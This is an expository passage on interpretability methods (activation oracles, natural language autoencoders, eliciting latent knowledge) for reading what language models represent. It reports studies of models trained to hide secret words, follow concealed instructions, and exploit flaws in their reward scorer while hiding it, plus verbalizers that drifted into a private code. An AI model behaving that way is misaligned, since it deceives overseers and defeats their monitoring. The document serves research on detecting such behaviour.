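Step 4 requires activations whose content the researchers know, so Pan and colleagues supplied that content through instructions. They told the target, for example, to talk like a pirate, and then asked the second model about the assistant's tone. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers. Some of the recorded activations came only from the user's message, so for these the second model had to find traces of an instruction given earlier in the text.

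The researchers who studied two-step questions had also copied activations into a second prompt, but they didn't train the model that read them. A model without this training has never received an activation in place of a word, so its readings are unreliable. Training solves this by adapting the second model to the target. Like a stitching connector, an adapted model can't support the strong claim, but it may still give people access to what the network represents.

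### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on about a million examples of three kinds: the LatentQA conversations, yes-or-no questions from seven classification tasks (such as "Is this statement true?"), and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the tokens whose activations were recorded. The prediction exercises need no labels, so they can be made from any text.

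They add the recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the placeholder, after rescaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

If $h = (3,4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0,20)$, then $v$ is rescaled to $(0,5)$ and the oracle continues with $(3,4) + (0,5) = (3,9)$. The rescaling preserves the direction of $v$ and discards its length, so an oracle can detect which concepts dominate an activation but not how strong the activation was overall.

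Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that conceal information. Other researchers had trained 20 copies of one model to play Taboo, in which a player hints at a word without saying it. From activations on prompts that didn't contain the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Another model received encoded instructions and followed them without revealing that it was doing so. The oracle identified these instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also did better than earlier methods at identifying the gender a model had learned to assume for its user.

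On one of the three tasks, however, a method that doesn't use activations did better than the oracle. It makes the model complete a message that the user seems to have started, with words like "The secret is". In another test, on models trained to give bad financial, medical or sporting advice, the oracle scored 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the bad advice. An existing tool scored about the same.

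The oracles had never seen activations from these altered models during training, so the results suggest a fairly general ability to read activations. But one oracle named the right word only 21% of the time, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it answers even when its confidence is low. A failed oracle, like a failed probe, doesn't show that the code is private. In ten of twelve comparisons, oracles did best when trained on all three kinds of data, so some of the failures probably come from too little training.

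### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

Suppose the oracle receives an activation recorded near the end of a film review and classifies the review as negative. The target may have represented that judgement, or the oracle may have recovered the words "a waste of two hours" from the activation and inferred the sentiment from them. The second possibility is called text inversion, and *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) proposed a test for it.

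In this test, a target model learns facts about invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food, and is then shown only the sentence "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle has to name the food, which it can't get from the text. According to Karvonen and colleagues, readers trained with LatentQA did not do significantly better than chance. In their own version with 100 invented people, accuracy for the open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with full training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

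These figures are hard to interpret, because the activations may not have contained the facts. The target models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A model may retrieve Maria Silva's favourite food only when a question calls for it, in which case an oracle can't read it from activations computed before then.

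*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds faults in the LatentQA conversations and in the word-prediction task, which rewards an oracle for recovering the surrounding text, the ability that makes text inversion possible. The paper proposes better conversations, text generated by the target itself, a stronger inserted signal, and activations from several layers and positions at once. It predicts larger gains from a better unsupervised task but did not find one. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and trained model.

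### A translator that says what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a more serious difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor takes in a plan and predicts what a camera will show afterwards, and a reporter reads the predictor's activations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to judge from the video.

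Two kinds of reporter would do well: a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents into words, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and outputs that.

To see why training may not separate them, suppose the predictor's activations contain two numbers. The first, $d$, is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't. The second, $p$, is 1 if a person watching the video would think it was there.

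| Situation | $d$ | $p$ | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A thief takes it and clumsily tapes a photo over the lens | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera flawless fake footage | 0 | 1 | No |

Suppose the reporter computes $ad + bp$, where 1 means "safe" and 0 means "gone". The translator has weights $(a, b) = (1, 0)$ and the simulator has $(0, 1)$. In the training data, $d$ and $p$ are always equal, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent therefore changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount at every step, and the starting weights determine the result. A reporter that starts at $(0.1, 0.7)$ ends at $(0.2, 0.8)$. For the fake footage, where $d = 0$ and $p = 1$, it outputs 0.8, which is close to "safe".

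People would see a diamond in the fourth situation and label it "safe", so only the simulator's weights would fit all four labels. If people could label that situation correctly, only the translator's weights would fit. Christiano and colleagues make the same point in general: even without human mistakes the two reporters have the same error, and mistakes favour the simulator.

They find it plausible that training could select the translator, because the predictor has already computed what is happening and the reporter only has to translate it. But they worry that translating may be the harder task. A predictor might represent what is at every point in space, and the translator would then have to search all those points for the diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* asks entrants to consider predictors so large that translating them takes far more computation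 than simulating a person. A preference for simple or fast reporters would then select the one that simulates a person.

Activation oracles have a similar weakness, since someone could answer their training questions from the text. An oracle trained on labelled statements to answer "Is this statement true?" might learn to report what the target represents as true, or what people generally believe. The Taboo results are encouraging because nobody could have guessed the secret word from the prompt. But the words were ordinary, and the researchers knew them and could check the answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues' hardest cases concern facts that people can't check.

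### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and a reconstructor, which sees only this text, tries to rebuild the activation. The closer the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ is to the original $h$, the higher the verbalizer's reward. The score is the share of variance explained,

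$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

In the diamond example, this gives the translator an advantage. A simulator describes both $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ as a safe diamond. If the two are equally common, the reconstructor's best guess is $(0.5, 1)$, with a squared error of 0.25 each time. A description that also mentions the fake footage allows a perfect reconstruction. *ELK contest submission*, a prize-winning entry in the Alignment Research Center's competition, used a similar idea by requiring the predictor to work from the reporter's output, so that a human simulator would lose information the predictor needed.

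The advantage of mentioning tampering shrinks if tampering is rare. If one in a thousand videos of a safe-looking diamond is fake, leaving out the tampering produces an average error of about 0.001, which training could easily fail to correct. The reward also doesn't require the words to have their usual meaning. "The diamond is safe" could stand for a real diamond and "the diamond is perfectly safe" for a fake one, as long as the reconstructor learned the difference.

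When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped a preparatory stage in early experiments, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The two models had developed a private code, although both started as copies of the same language model. In the final method, the preparatory stage trains both models on Claude-written summaries of the text, and a penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from ordinary language. The descriptions stayed readable while the FVE rose from 0.3–0.4 after the preparatory stage to 0.6–0.8.

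They also tested whether the readable descriptions contained a hidden code, in which case rewording them should destroy information. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. So the reconstructor relied mostly on the meaning of the words, at least in a loose sense.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows how loose that sense can be. It trained verbalizers for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and in one version used deliberately false descriptions in the preparatory stage. Another Claude model then judged how many of the finished verbalizers' claims were true of the text.

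| Descriptions used at the start | Final FVE | Claims true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Claude's deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Two verbalizers can therefore get nearly the same score even when one makes true claims about ten times as often as the other. Training also made the normal verbalizer less truthful, since 21% of its claims had been true after the preparatory stage. But when the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, training removed it within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstruction.

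A few true details probably account for most of the FVE. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a verbalizer trained only on the paragraph about the ending reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment used a small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic used, and larger verbalizers are more accurate. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details were. Yet its FVE was lower, at 0.61, so FVE is a poor guide to which model's descriptions are more truthful.

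*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it. It cites Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. His verbalizer's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. The irregular code for coloured shapes also identified every object without describing any of them.

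### Same text, different activations

One strategy in the competition was to compare pairs of situations with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The Alignment Research Center points out that a human simulator has to give the same answer in both situations, while a translator should be able to tell them apart.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to three copies of a language model, each of which had learned a different Taboo word. A verbalizer, a network that puts another network's activations into words, produced a different answer for each copy. It can't have done this just by reconstructing the input text, because the text was the same. It also can't have learned the copies' words in its own training, because it was trained only on the original model.

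Subtraction can also remove the influence of the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran an original model and its Taboo-playing copy on the same input and gave the verbalizer only the difference between their activations. This revealed the secret word for most of the copies. Further training on such differences improved the results on copies left out of that training.

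These experiments use secrets that researchers deliberately added. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looks at information a model picks up by itself, such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B about such attributes in 32 wordings. They gave it either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its activations from reading that text. For almost every wording, it was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

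The model's activations therefore seem to contain information that the model can't readily report but that the verbalizer makes usable. Alternatively, the verbalizer, which has had extra training, may recover the text and be better than the original model at guessing where its author comes from. A verbalizer trained on another model's activations and given the same essays might help to separate these explanations.

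Anthropic's own audit has a similar ambiguity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motive. Its training included invented documents about a fictional research paper, which listed flaws in the kind of system that scored the model's answers. The model had learned to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Agents with a verbalizer could discover the motive without seeing the training data. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its descriptions may have drawn on what its own weights had retained of the invented research. That may be just as useful to someone auditing a model, but it is weaker evidence that the verbalizer read the motive from the activations.

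### What interventions add

A defender of these methods can reply that the descriptions can be checked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbalizer's description of Claude's activation at the end of that line, before Claude had written the next one, mentioned a rabbit. To check this, they edited a copy of the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They put both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. With a strong enough change, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time.

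The edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token's activation and altered the activation to match. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the activation. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" was a possible answer, so the description seems to have captured something Claude used to choose a number.

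Such experiments also show that the edited words have roughly their usual meaning. If "penalty" had been an arbitrary signal between the verbalizer and the reconstructor, there would be no reason for the edit to have the effect a person would expect. But each edit tests only the words it changes. The description of the couplet also contained invented quotations, and the edit's success is not evidence for them.

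Checks of this kind could help with the diamond too. Suppose the predictor also predicts the reading of a scale under the diamond, and the reporter's answer is that the diamond is gone. Changing "gone" to "there" should then change the predicted weight but not the predicted video. A human simulator's answer would fail this test if it was unrelated to the part of the predictor that affects the scale.

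This works only if the missing diamond makes a difference to something people can observe. The Alignment Research Center asks for methods that still work when no later action could reveal the tampering, for example because the sensors now show a convincing simulation. The two answers may then lead to identical predictions for every sensor. The centre deliberately chose the worst case, and real systems may often be easier to check. Even so, interventions are most useful where people already have some idea of what should happen.

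### Training the model to be readable

Pope proposed training the model that people want to read, rather than only its reader, so that many different student models could use its hidden representations. He considered leaving the main model unchanged and training a separate module to translate for the students, but thought this would be like training only the last layer of a language model. He expected the main model to learn more useful representations if it had to adapt as well.

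In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's competition, others argued that changing how the predictor learns takes a lot of extra compute. If alien concepts make its reasoning more efficient, a predictor that has to use human ones may lose out to competitors without that restriction. Extra compute for the reporter matters less, because if training the reporter takes a tenth as much compute as training the predictor, doubling it adds only another tenth of the predictor's compute.

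Pope thought his proposal might make a model more competitive, because developers can offer more capable products at lower cost when a model's knowledge is easy to pass on to smaller models. Both sides could be right about different models, since the concepts that small models can learn are not always the ones that work best in a large model.

For human readers, the choice of students matters more. In the sender-receiver games, adding receivers did little to make a code more regular unless something also made the receivers' task harder. Students with different architectures, training data and abilities would probably restrict the code more than many copies of one model. But if they all adapt to the main model throughout training, they can learn conventions that people don't know, as Anthropic's early verbalizers and reconstructors did. Those models produced readable descriptions only after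 researchers had started them on human language and penalized them for departing from it. Pope's students might need a similar restriction, and even then their words could be as misleading as the false descriptions that scored nearly as well as the normal ones.
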